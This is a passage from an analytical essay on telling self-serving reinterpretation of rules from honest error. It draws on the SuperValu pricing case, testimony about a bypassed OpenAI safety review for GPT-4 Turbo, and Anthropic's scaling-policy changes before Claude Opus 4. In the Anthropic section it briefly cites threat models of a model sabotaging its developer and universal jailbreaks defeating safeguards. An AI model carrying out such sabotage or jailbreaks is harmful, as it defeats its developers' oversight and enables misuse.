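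| Has come to believe a convenient reading | Probably not | A manager who wants the launch persuades herself that no test is needed |
| Honestly misunderstands the rule | No | The drafters have left and their successors guess wrong |

The Act therefore does not cover every case of motivated reinterpretation, because people who sincerely believe a convenient reading lack the awareness it requires. Some of them might still be liable under a broader standard used in some civil cases, which treats a person as reckless for running a risk so obvious that he should have known about it. The Court did not decide whether that standard could apply to false claims.

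The companies also relied on an old principle that a false statement about the law is not fraud, since what a rule means is a matter of opinion. The Court replied that the companies had submitted particular prices as their usual ones, which implied facts about what they charged, and had not offered an opinion about the meaning of "usual and customary". It compared this to a plumber who falsely says that his work on a house complied with state law.

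### Emails against testimony

Because the trial court had decided the case without a trial, the Supreme Court had to read the evidence in the whistleblowers' favour and did not decide what the executives believed. Much of that evidence came from the companies' own files. SuperValu's executives called their price matching approach "stealthy", and executives at both companies worried that state agencies or the middlemen would find out about the discounts. One Safeway executive wrote that the company might "have some issues" with its usual prices, and that a matched price became the usual price for that day. Safeway told staff to match Walmart's prices but not to "put any of this in writing to stores", because its official policy was not to match.

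Wanting to hide something from a regulator does not prove that a person thinks it is illegal, as with the GM manager who removed "stall" from a bulletin. The Safeway executive's remark about matched prices is stronger evidence because it contains the reading the company later disputed.

One of SuperValu's calculations shows a motive and some understanding of the rule. Its vice-president of prescription services estimated that copying Walmart's programme would cost $40–50 million if the company had to report $4 to the middlemen as its usual price. Executives instead presented price matching as an "exception" made for customer service. They evidently knew that an openly advertised $4 price would probably count as the usual price. However, designing a programme to stay outside a rule is lawful if the designers honestly believe it does, so the estimate alone does not show that they thought their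 claims were false.

In another internal message, which is harder to explain, SuperValu executives acknowledged that treating price matching as "routine" would "affect the integrity" of the usual price they reported, and called it "a slippery slope". They could sincerely have thought that rare exceptions did not count. But by 2012, most cash sales of many top-selling drugs were at matched prices. By the executives' own reasoning, the company then had good reason to check whether its reported prices were still accurate.

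SuperValu had also received reminders from middlemen that the usual price must include all applicable discounts, including a competitor's matched price. One middleman's notice is weaker evidence than it seems, because contracts differed and executives might have thought that each definition applied only to that middleman's customers. If so, they should still have reported the matched prices to the middlemen that asked for them. St. Eve noted that SuperValu never reported its discount prices as its usual ones to any middleman or state agency. It did not start after the Kmart ruling in May 2016, and it ended the programme that December.

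### A finding of knowledge without damages

The case returned to the trial court, where a three-and-a-half-week trial began in February 2025. Judge Myerscough (2025, *United States v. Supervalu Inc*) told the jurors that they did not have to decide whether the claims were false, only whether SuperValu had known they were false and whether the claims had caused the government damages.

Every SuperValu executive who testified said the company had matched prices before 2001 and that they had believed this did not affect its usual price. If so, the favourable reading came before Walmart's programme gave the company a strong reason to want it, and the timing test counts in SuperValu's favour. The evidence would be weaker if matching had been rare in those years, because nobody would have needed to ask whether it changed the usual price. SuperValu also maintained that its internal and external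 communications showed an honest belief that the sticker price was its usual price, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Jury Clears SuperValu of Liability in Whistleblower FCA Prescription Pricing Case*.

The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but did not find that they had caused the government damages. King & Spalding's *Health Headlines* reported similar answers about claims to the State of Illinois. SuperValu won the case, although the whistleblowers had alleged that it gained $123 million. The way Medicare pays for drugs may explain the answer on damages. According to Mondaq, overcharging for a Medicare patient's prescription would not necessarily have cost the government money.

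The whistleblowers asked for civil penalties regardless of damages. Some appeals courts allow this, but the Seventh Circuit has not decided the question, and Myerscough had told the jury that SuperValu could be liable only if the government was damaged. In October 2025 she refused to order a new trial. She also rejected SuperValu's request to overturn the finding on knowledge, because a rational jury could have believed the emails over the executives.

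The jury had to answer yes if any of the three forms of knowledge was more likely than not, and the judge did not ask which, so the finding does not identify one. Some jurors may have thought that the executives lied about what they had believed, and others that they had noticed a serious risk and carried on. Neither version fits an honest misunderstanding. The verdict also shows that a jury can find that a company acted in bad faith even when nobody has proved any harm. A developer could likewise be found to have acted in bad faith even if its looser reading of a safety provision led to no accident.

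### How far the ruling applies to safety frameworks

Most of the Court's reasoning about evidence also applies to AI safety rules. Even a sensible reading does not show what the people who released the model believed if the company's lawyers developed it after criticism began. Ambiguity does not show that those people were confused either, since they may have learned the intended meaning elsewhere. The equivalent of the police officer's warning could be a drafter's comment, a briefing for new staff or the way the company applied the provision to an earlier model. An executive's statements to reporters when the framework came out would also count, and outsiders can check them.

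The plumber's example also applies to AI companies. A company that says "we read this provision as requiring X" is stating an opinion about what the provision means. If it says that a model went through every test its framework requires, it is also implying facts about which tests it ran, and those facts may be checkable even if the dispute over wording is never resolved.

But the pharmacies were interpreting someone else's rule. They could have asked the state agencies or the middlemen what it meant, and a court could decide who was right. An AI company is interpreting its own words. It has less excuse for confusion, because it could have written more clearly and may still employ the drafters, but its reading is also harder to prove wrong. Critics may rely on the ordinary meaning of the published words, while the company can reply that only its own staff know the intended meaning. Outside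 California, where SB 53 applies, there may be nobody with the authority to settle that question. Records from the drafting period would then be important evidence of both what the provision meant and what the company believed.

SuperValu also differed from an AI company in that it could not rewrite the rules it was interpreting. It had to report the lower prices to Medicaid, end the discounts, or find a reading that let it keep the discounts without reporting the lower prices. An AI company that finds a provision too burdensome can change it openly and accept the criticism. If it leaves the text alone and announces a looser reading, it should be able to explain why it did not amend. There may be an honest explanation, since staff who believe the words already allow the release would see nothing to amend. If the company does amend the text and calls the change a clarification, the new wording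 is no better evidence of the old meaning than any other argument written afterwards.

The greatest obstacle is lack of access to company files. Outsiders can judge from the published text whether a reasonable person could hold a reading, but finding out what SuperValu believed took subpoenas, a jury and 14 years. Critics of AI companies can therefore usually apply only the reasonableness test, which the Supreme Court rejected. An unreasonable reading is strong evidence against the company, but critics learn little from a reasonable one about whether anyone held it.

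### Whether companies will stop writing down their doubts

If emails can defeat executives' testimony, companies have a reason to produce fewer candid emails, and conscientious employees may be the most exposed. Suppose an engineer writes that a safety provision might require another month of testing, and her colleagues carefully consider this and reject it. If critics later obtain her message, it shows that the company was aware of a risk. If she had kept quiet, her colleagues would seem to have acted in good faith. Under the Seventh Circuit's test, her message would often have been harmless, because the company's beliefs would not have mattered if its reading of the provision was reasonable.

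The objection has force, but the Seventh Circuit's test protected candid records only by making them irrelevant, and it gave an honest company no legal reason to record why it thought its reading was right. Under the Supreme Court's test, such a record may be the company's best defence, as SuperValu tried to show with its own communications. Because reckless disregard requires an unjustifiable risk, the engineer's message is also much less damaging if her colleagues replied and explained why they disagreed than if nobody answered her.

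Companies were tempted to avoid written records before the 2023 decision. Years earlier, Safeway's managers told staff not to put price matching in writing, and someone kept a copy of that instruction, which became evidence against the company. Managers who want to leave no record have to tell their staff, and they often do so in writing. A more careful company might send its doubts to its lawyers, whose advice it can usually keep confidential. Outsiders then couldn't see the record, even though it existed.

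Requiring staff to write down their interpretations in advance would help here too, because a missing note would then be evidence of concealment, which at present it barely is. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest staff now fail to write a note eight times in ten, and staff with something to hide nine times in ten. A missing note is then only 1.1 times as likely from the second group. If the company required notes, honest staff might omit them one time in ten and the others six times in ten. An observer who began with even odds should then, on finding no note, put the chance of concealment at 86 per cent. The requirement also has a drawback. People who know that a regulator may read their notes will write them less candidly than SuperValu's executives wrote their emails to one another.

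## OpenAI's safety board and the release of GPT-4 Turbo

The whistleblowers needed subpoenas to learn what SuperValu's executives had written to one another. Disputes over AI companies' safety rules rarely reach that stage, but some details of one became public in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through a safety review. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he gave a different account.

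### A review shared with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board reviewed new OpenAI models before release. Press accounts also call it the joint safety board, because OpenAI ran it with Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The review was an internal rule, since OpenAI did not publish the first version of its Preparedness Framework until December 2023. Press accounts describe the safety board's job but do not quote its rules.

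The scope of the review is hard to judge. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 as a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, which it had released in March. Someone could honestly think that a cheaper version of a reviewed model did not need a second review, or that any model with new weights needed one.

An earlier episode suggests how OpenAI had applied the rule. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If individual enhancements needed approval, a whole new version probably did too. But GPT-4 was still unreleased then, so the episode does not show how OpenAI treated changes to a model already on sale.

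### What Murati said under oath

Murati was well placed to know what the review covered. She supervised OpenAI's safety, engineering, research and product teams and was the company's main contact for the Microsoft partnership, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes.

On 6 May 2026, the court played a video of former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, she found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). By her account, she sent the model to the safety board anyway. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), drawing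 on The Verge's coverage, reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

Neither of these reports names the model. The name comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, relayed by Windows Central, of a screenshot purportedly from Murati's Slack messages. In it, Altman indicated that the legal team did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint safety board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted him. The details match Murati's testimony so closely that both accounts almost certainly concern the same episode, but this is still an inference.

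The New Yorker published another version, summarised by Gizmodo, that drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist. In it, Altman cited Kwon, the general counsel, who told Murati that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The lower-case name suggests that the New Yorker was quoting a typed message. If so, Kwon's reply was written at the time and is better evidence of the mismatch than anything Murati could remember years later.

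The screenshot, the memos and the testimony may all go back to a single exchange, so an observer should count them as one piece of evidence. Windows Central reported that Sutskever and Murati had both been collecting evidence about Altman's conduct, so Sutskever's memos may rely on Murati's messages.

### Asking the authority behind a looser reading

People who defend a looser reading often cite someone else's authority, such as a lawyer, the provision's drafter or a regulator. Asking that person is one of the easiest ways to test the claim. Murati only had to ask one colleague one question, and did not need to work out what the safety board's rules meant or what Altman wanted.

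The test was also unusually informative because Kwon worked for Altman. A general counsel has some reason to support his chief executive, so if Kwon had confirmed the clearance, a sceptic could have suspected loyalty. His answer is more credible because contradicting Altman was more awkward for him.

But Murati's check could establish only whether the lawyers supported the looser reading, not whether Altman knew that they didn't. Her "no" in the deposition doesn't settle this either, since people say that someone wasn't telling the truth both when he lied and when he was wrong. Even if she meant that he lied, she was giving her opinion of his state of mind.

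Two such accounts can honestly differ for several reasons. Altman may have asked Kwon a narrower question, such as whether the contract with Microsoft required a review, and taken the answer as a general clearance. Kwon may have given a casual opinion and become more careful when the chief technology officer asked him directly. Another lawyer may have told Altman, without Kwon's knowledge, that no review was necessary. That last possibility depends on whom Altman cited, and the sources disagree. If he cited the legal department, as Murati testified, someone else there could have cleared the model despite Kwon's confusion. If he cited Kwon personally, as in Gizmodo's summary, Kwon's answer contradicts him directly.

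An example with invented figures shows how much these possibilities matter, though the figures are not an estimate of Altman's honesty. Suppose the lawyer contradicts a manager 95 times in 100 when the manager has invented a legal clearance, and 10 times in 100 when he has honestly passed on what he thinks he heard. A contradiction is then 9.5 times as likely if the manager invented the clearance, so an observer who began with even odds should put the chance of invention at about 90 per cent.

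The starting probability should probably be lower than even, though, because most managers who say the lawyers have approved something are right. If only one such claim in 20 is invented, the same contradiction raises the probability of invention from 5 per cent to about 33 per cent. If managers also garble legal advice 30 times in 100, it rises only to about 14 per cent. The contradiction is still a good reason to send the model for review, as Murati says she did, but it may be weak evidence that the manager lied.

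The ease of checking Altman's claim is also weak evidence about his motive. Murati could contact Kwon within minutes, so inventing a clearance carried a high risk of exposure. Altman might not have worried about that if he was used to colleagues taking his word. And if he was unsure what the lawyers had said, he could have asked Kwon just as easily before telling Murati.

Genuine forgetting explains little about this episode, because OpenAI's review process was recent and the people who understood it were still at the company. If this was not motivated reinterpretation, it was an honest misunderstanding about what the lawyers had said.

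### Timing and direction

The timing test adds almost nothing, since the question of a pre-release review arises only when a release is close.

The direction test looks worse for Altman, because in both the 2022 episode and the GPT-4 Turbo episode he reportedly told colleagues that a safety requirement was satisfied or did not apply, and someone who checked found otherwise. Toner's discovery may also be better evidence than Kwon's answer. According to Gizmodo's summary, a director asked for documentation of the approvals, which would make mishearing less likely. However, Gizmodo describes Altman's claim as covering GPT-4 itself, while the summary of Hagey's reporting describes three enhancements, of which the safety board had approved one. Altman could more easily have made an honest mistake about three separate approvals than about whether the model had any approval at all.

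Two cases are also a small sample, and both became public through people who distrusted Altman. Toner testified that the directors fired him over "a pattern of behavior", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Directors who believed there was a pattern had a reason to look for examples that fit it. Nobody has compiled the times when Altman relayed an approval correctly, or when he told staff that a review was necessary and the lawyers disagreed.

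Murati said she was concerned about a broader habit, "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If she was right, Altman's account often differed from other people's at OpenAI, including on matters unrelated to safety. That makes a misstatement about the review more likely, but it does not show that he wanted to weaken the review in particular.

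### The witnesses and their interests

Murati testified under penalty of perjury about a conversation she had taken part in. However, she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and she was testifying in a lawsuit brought by another competitor. Her behaviour in 2023 makes simple hostility less likely. When the directors fired Altman 11 days after the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo, she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed them for a fuller justification. Critics could infer that she did not consider the episode very serious at the time. But she also said she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and she could have wanted him back for that reason, whatever she thought of his honesty.

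Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a 2023 memo to the directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". His confirmation does not establish that every incident in the memo happened as he described. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, but he said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, so his change of side was not a retraction. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is online and includes both the questions and the answers. Press reports of Murati's deposition give only isolated remarks, without the follow-up questions that might have shown whether a statement was a mistake or a lie.

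Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest and told the jury he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither Bloomberg nor Ortutay and O'Brien report an answer about the safety board. A general denial is about equally likely from someone who lied and someone who misunderstood a lawyer. A specific account of whom he had asked and what they told him would have been much more useful, because Kwon could have confirmed or disputed it.

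### An internal review and a verdict on other grounds

OpenAI had already closed one inquiry into Altman's dismissal, conducted by the law firm WilmerHale. The company's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune (2024) reported. It also stated that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development.

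That does not necessarily conflict with Murati's account. A director who heard that Altman had misreported a legal opinion might worry about his candour without thinking that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, especially if the model went through review anyway. But outsiders cannot tell from the summary whether WilmerHale examined the exchange with Kwon or what it concluded. GM also commissioned the Valukas report into its own conduct, but that report set out facts that critics could check against other records.

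The trial did not settle the matter either. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

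The verdict therefore neither supports nor undermines Murati's testimony, because nobody asked the jury what Altman believed about the safety board. The SuperValu jury, by contrast, had to decide what the company knew. Molo told reporters he was preparing an appeal, according to SFist (2026). Even if the appeal succeeded, it would revive a dispute about OpenAI's charitable purpose, in which GPT-4 Turbo would again matter mainly as evidence of Altman's character.

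### Records that could separate a mistake from a falsehood

The most useful record would show what passed between Altman and the lawyers before he spoke to Murati. Each explanation predicts something different.

| What happened | What the earlier record would show | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Altman made up the clearance | No lawyer had discussed the review with him | Knowing pretence |
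| Another lawyer gave the clearance | A message or note from that lawyer | Altman's statement was accurate, and Kwon did not know |
| Altman misunderstood a narrower answer | Advice on a related question | Honest error or sincere bias |
| Altman took a doubtful answer as a yes | A hedged opinion, perhaps with a promise to check | Honest error or sincere bias |

A lack of messages would not prove that Altman made up the legal advice, because he could have spoken to a lawyer in person. It would help to have Kwon testify under oath about whether he and Altman had ever discussed the model and the safety board, and exactly what Murati had asked him. The wording of her question matters because Kwon's answer to "Did you tell Sam this doesn't need a review?" would help show whether Altman repeated the advice correctly, while his answer to "Does this need a review?" would show only whether he agreed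 with it.

The full Slack exchange would show whether Altman cited Kwon or the department, and whether he sounded certain. The safety board's written rules and its list of earlier reviews would show whether a lawyer could reasonably have exempted a faster version of GPT-4 from review. If similar versions had always been reviewed, it would be harder to believe that a lawyer had honestly cleared this one.

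Altman's response to the correction would also be informative. If he had misunderstood, he would probably accept Kwon's answer or name the lawyer who had told him otherwise. If he instead offered a new reason to skip the review, or repeated the claim to someone who had not spoken to Kwon, a misunderstanding would be much less plausible.

OpenAI holds most of these records and can usually keep legal advice confidential, so a lawyer's supposed approval is convenient to cite to outsiders. The problem is easier to fix inside a company. If a clearance counted only when the lawyer sent it directly to the person responsible for the review, a manager who wanted the release would no longer relay it. Honest mismatches would also become rarer. If they fell to one in 100 in the earlier example, a contradiction would raise the chance that the approval was invented from 5 per cent to about 83 per cent.

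## Anthropic's changes to its rules around Claude Opus 4

The argument over GPT-4 Turbo depended on private messages, but Anthropic publishes the RSP, keeps old versions on its website and lists changes in a changelog, so outsiders can check what a provision used to require. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 22 May 2025 the company announced it was protecting its new model, Claude Opus 4, with ASL-3 safeguards. No earlier Anthropic model had needed them. In the eight weeks before the release, Anthropic dropped one promise from the RSP and narrowed another.

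ASL-3 combines a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to stop people from using a model for catastrophic harm, such as building biological weapons. The security standard requires it to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Under version 2.0 of the policy (2024), the officer or the chief executive also decides what an unintentionally ambiguous provision means, and the company aims to clarify the wording in the next version. Anthropic also promised in version 2.0 to record "any differences" between versions in its changelog.

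### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but not ASL-4, because nobody had yet built a model that would need it. It committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Another passage was stricter: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". Anthropic explained that this meant before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. In a summary table, it promised to define both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would detect those capabilities early.

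Anthropic also recorded the purpose, which was to always have rules in place for its next model without having to write the rules for every future level at once. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests before anyone had written tests for ASL-4, the company could keep training without knowing when to stop.

The promise to "define ASL-4" could have included describing the ASL-4 safeguards, since according to a footnote "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures. But wherever Anthropic spelled the promise out, it mentioned only capabilities and evaluations, and it thought it was too early to say confidently what the safeguards should be. On the narrowest fair reading, Anthropic still had to publish a definition of the capabilities and a set of evaluations before it trained a model beyond the ASL-3 trigger.

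In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic promised only to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and to check any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. The promise no longer covered the tests, and the deadline had moved from training to deployment. Anthropic listed neither change in the changelog, but it did announce there that it would stop relying on tests specified in advance for any threshold, because such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. An attentive reader could have inferred that the ASL-4 tests would be dropped too, but not that the deadline had moved.

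In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped what remained of its commitment to define evaluations for the next safety level in advance. It wrote in the policy's changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. It argued that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for models that can do AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

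On its website, however, Anthropic (2026) summarises version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified which thresholds would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. The summary covers the new thresholds and the new promise but leaves out the promise Anthropic had dropped. Someone who read only the website would have thought the company had only added commitments.

### The replies to the critics

On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had deployed an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning sign evaluations, which the current policy lacked. It also amended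 the article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a PDF linked from its website.

In a similar exchange on an online forum, a critic accused Anthropic of reaching ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 and of quietly walking back its commitment. A commenter writing as an Anthropic employee called this false, because the policy contained two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both. The critic apologised and withdrew the accusation, remembering the promise as covering only thresholds. The Obsolete article's writer then quoted the 2023 wording to show that it had also covered evaluations.

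Anthropic had not abandoned ASL-4, since it had written thresholds above ASL-3 and tested its model against them. But it had not kept a more specific 2023 promise in its original form. The word "false" fits the claim that ASL-4 had no thresholds, but not the claim that Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment, because the company acknowledged the withdrawal in its changelog.

Uncertainty about whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protection would not have suspended Anthropic's promise. When it released the model, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether this protection was required, and it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. Anthropic might have argued from this that it never reached ASL-3, but the 2023 deadline depended on a model triggering the warning tests, which Anthropic had designed to go off before a model became dangerous.

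### Whether staff had forgotten the promise

The people who wrote version 2.1 had not forgotten the old promise. In the changelog, they described it accurately, including the word "evaluations", and explained why they no longer wanted it. They wrote the entry almost two months before the press criticised them, so it is a contemporaneous record. They also acknowledged that the old provision required more, and did not claim that it had always meant something looser.

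Other people at the company seem to have known the history less well. The spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, but if that version had ended the promise completely, there would have been nothing left to give up in March 2025. On the forum, Anthropic's defender misidentified one of the thresholds. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. This was probably an honest mistake, since the numbering makes it easy to make and the company gained nothing from it. The policy contained two thresholds for ASL-4 either way.

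The critic's apology shows that he too remembered the promise as one about thresholds, though he had every reason to remember it as demanding. If a hostile reader can forget the evaluations, Anthropic's staff could also have forgotten them without being influenced by self-interest. Their omission is therefore only weak evidence of self-serving memory, though they had easier access to the original text and more reason to check it.

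The question of motive is therefore about the decision to drop the promise. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for models it expected to release soon. By March 2025 it probably knew that the promise would soon constrain it. A company looking for a way out would act at that point, but that is also when staff who had never tried to write ASL-4 tests would discover that the levels didn't fit.

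It would help to know when Anthropic's staff wrote the tests they ran on Opus 4 for the higher thresholds. If they finished the tests before training the model past the ASL-3 trigger, the company had in substance done what it promised in 2023 and gained little by dropping the promise. If they wrote them afterwards, keeping the promise would have meant stopping training or admitting a breach. Dated drafts would settle this, and Anthropic could release the dates without revealing the tests.

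### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, and narrowed the range of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Since October 2024, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence. Under the new version, Anthropic excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, and promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk".

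The new footnote counts an employee as a sophisticated insider if she has persistent access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, even if she has no unusual skill at theft. The main text of the policy still lists internal employees among the people the standard covers, so only readers who check the footnote learn that the standard excludes the employees best placed to steal a model.

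Anthropic disclosed this change better than the previous one. It quoted the old exclusion on both the website and in the changelog, which shows that it had not forgotten the wording itself. But it called the revision "minor" on the website, and it didn't explain in either place that "sophisticated" referred to access. Whether the revision was minor depends on how many employees can request access to those systems. Anthropic gave no number and said only that the group of potential thieves was relatively small.

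Anthropic based its argument on its threat models, or accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft, so a few employees capable of theft would not change the risk much. For models that can automate AI research, it feared that the model itself might sabotage the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

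Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the release. He argued that someone might steal a valuable model for some other purpose and it might then spread to people who wanted weapons, or that a reckless or hostile developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The standard still covers organised cybercrime groups, and he doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against them without being protected against its own staff.

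Anthropic's earlier documents support both sides. In 2023, Anthropic justified ASL-3 security mainly by the danger that a malicious or careless person would steal a model and use it, which is close to Greenblatt's concern. But in the same document it sketched ASL-4 as the level at which theft should be prohibitively costly even for a state helped by many employees, so the drafters already meant to leave some insider threats to the higher level. Version 2.2 moved the line between the levels, and the 2023 text does not show where the drafters would have put it.

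A list of planned ASL-3 safeguards from October 2024 is better evidence of how Anthropic understood the standard before a product depended on it. Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights and to grant temporary access only with a justification and another employee's approval. Those controls would have restrained the same people whom the company excluded in May 2025. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, so it was free to abandon them, but it may have carried them out in full. The exclusion would have been very useful to Anthropic if it had fallen behind on the plans, but would have saved it little effort if it had completed them.

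### Explanations for the timing

Greenblatt mainly suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been in breach of the RSP from when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection until it changed the policy. He acknowledged that he couldn't show this and described several ways Anthropic could have complied throughout.

The company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. The RSP allows interim measures that give the same assurance as ASL-3, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them and share their plan with the board and the Trust. The company could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage. A plan sent to the board before 14 May would support this explanation.

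A late security assessment might instead have found a weakness that Anthropic then covered with temporary measures until the new version took effect. In that case, the files should contain the assessment, dated shortly before 14 May, followed by an interim plan. Greenblatt thought relying on a last-minute assessment for compliance would be bad, but it would not be a breach.

It is also technically possible that Anthropic decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. The stronger security requirement would then have applied only under the new wording. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that the company made a major safety decision at most eight days before the release. He thought it would be especially bad if staff had deliberately delayed the tests until the standard was lower. The date on the Capability Report, which records Anthropic's test results,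 would show when the company made the decision, and the test logs would show whether anyone had delayed the tests.

Greenblatt's list leaves out an innocent explanation of why Anthropic amended the footnote when it did. Anthropic had committed to audits of its security controls, and an auditor can check who has access to a system more easily than whether a company has mitigated "most" insider risk. If Anthropic's auditors had asked for a definition they could test, their request would predate the amendment. Such a request would explain why Anthropic defined the term, but not why it chose a definition that excludes so many people.

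If Anthropic was in breach, its files would show that it had classified Opus 4 as needing ASL-3 protection before 14 May, had no interim plan, and held weights in systems that did not meet the old standard. The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to notify the board promptly of any breach that poses a material risk, so there might also be a notice. None of these documents is public.

The date of the correction is weaker evidence that it was self-serving than it looks. Anthropic revised the RSP three times between September 2023 and the release of Opus 4. If the revisions had fallen on random days, the chance that at least one would land in the last eight days before the release was about 4 per cent. But Opus 4 was the first model to which the ASL-3 standard applied, so somebody at Anthropic must have gone through the requirements line by line shortly before the release. If nine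 in ten self-serving corrections to the footnote would come in that period, and six in ten honest ones, the timing is only 1.5 times as likely for a self-serving correction as for an honest one. An observer who began with even odds should then put the chance that the correction was self-serving at 60 per cent.

Even if the change was self-serving, it was not strictly a reinterpretation, because Anthropic amended the text instead of claiming that it already excluded these employees. The argument about threat models may still have been sincere but biased. Greenblatt himself believed that Anthropic's employees did not see the RSP as a public relations exercise. Another commenter expected more cuts like this but thought they would feel like necessary updates to the people making them.

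### The lapses Anthropic reported itself

In October 2024, when it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the RSP. Anthropic reported four ways in which it had not met "the full letter" of the policy:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous capabilities without updating the policy.
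- It left some basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting the model reason step by step, so the tests may have understated what the model could do.
- It did not design the evaluations in one domain to guarantee the safety buffer that the policy required, under which tests should go off well before a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They look like ordinary mistakes, because a three-day delay had little commercial value and Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve the tests.

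Anthropic's rules were ambiguous about whether changing the placeholder tasks required a formal update. In 2023, Anthropic had written that its five sample tasks would "almost certainly change substantially", which suggests that staff could replace them freely. But it had also defined the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy by a model's success rate on those tasks, so replacing them arguably changed the threshold, which required a formal update. Anthropic could have adopted the more lenient reading and reported nothing, but it listed the episode as a possible breach.

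Anthropic's admissions of lapses are some evidence that it does not always choose the convenient reading of its rules, but admitting a small lapse does a company little harm and makes it look candid. A company that reinterpreted rules only when a major product was at stake would also have admitted being three days late. The admissions would be stronger evidence if one of them had hurt Anthropic.

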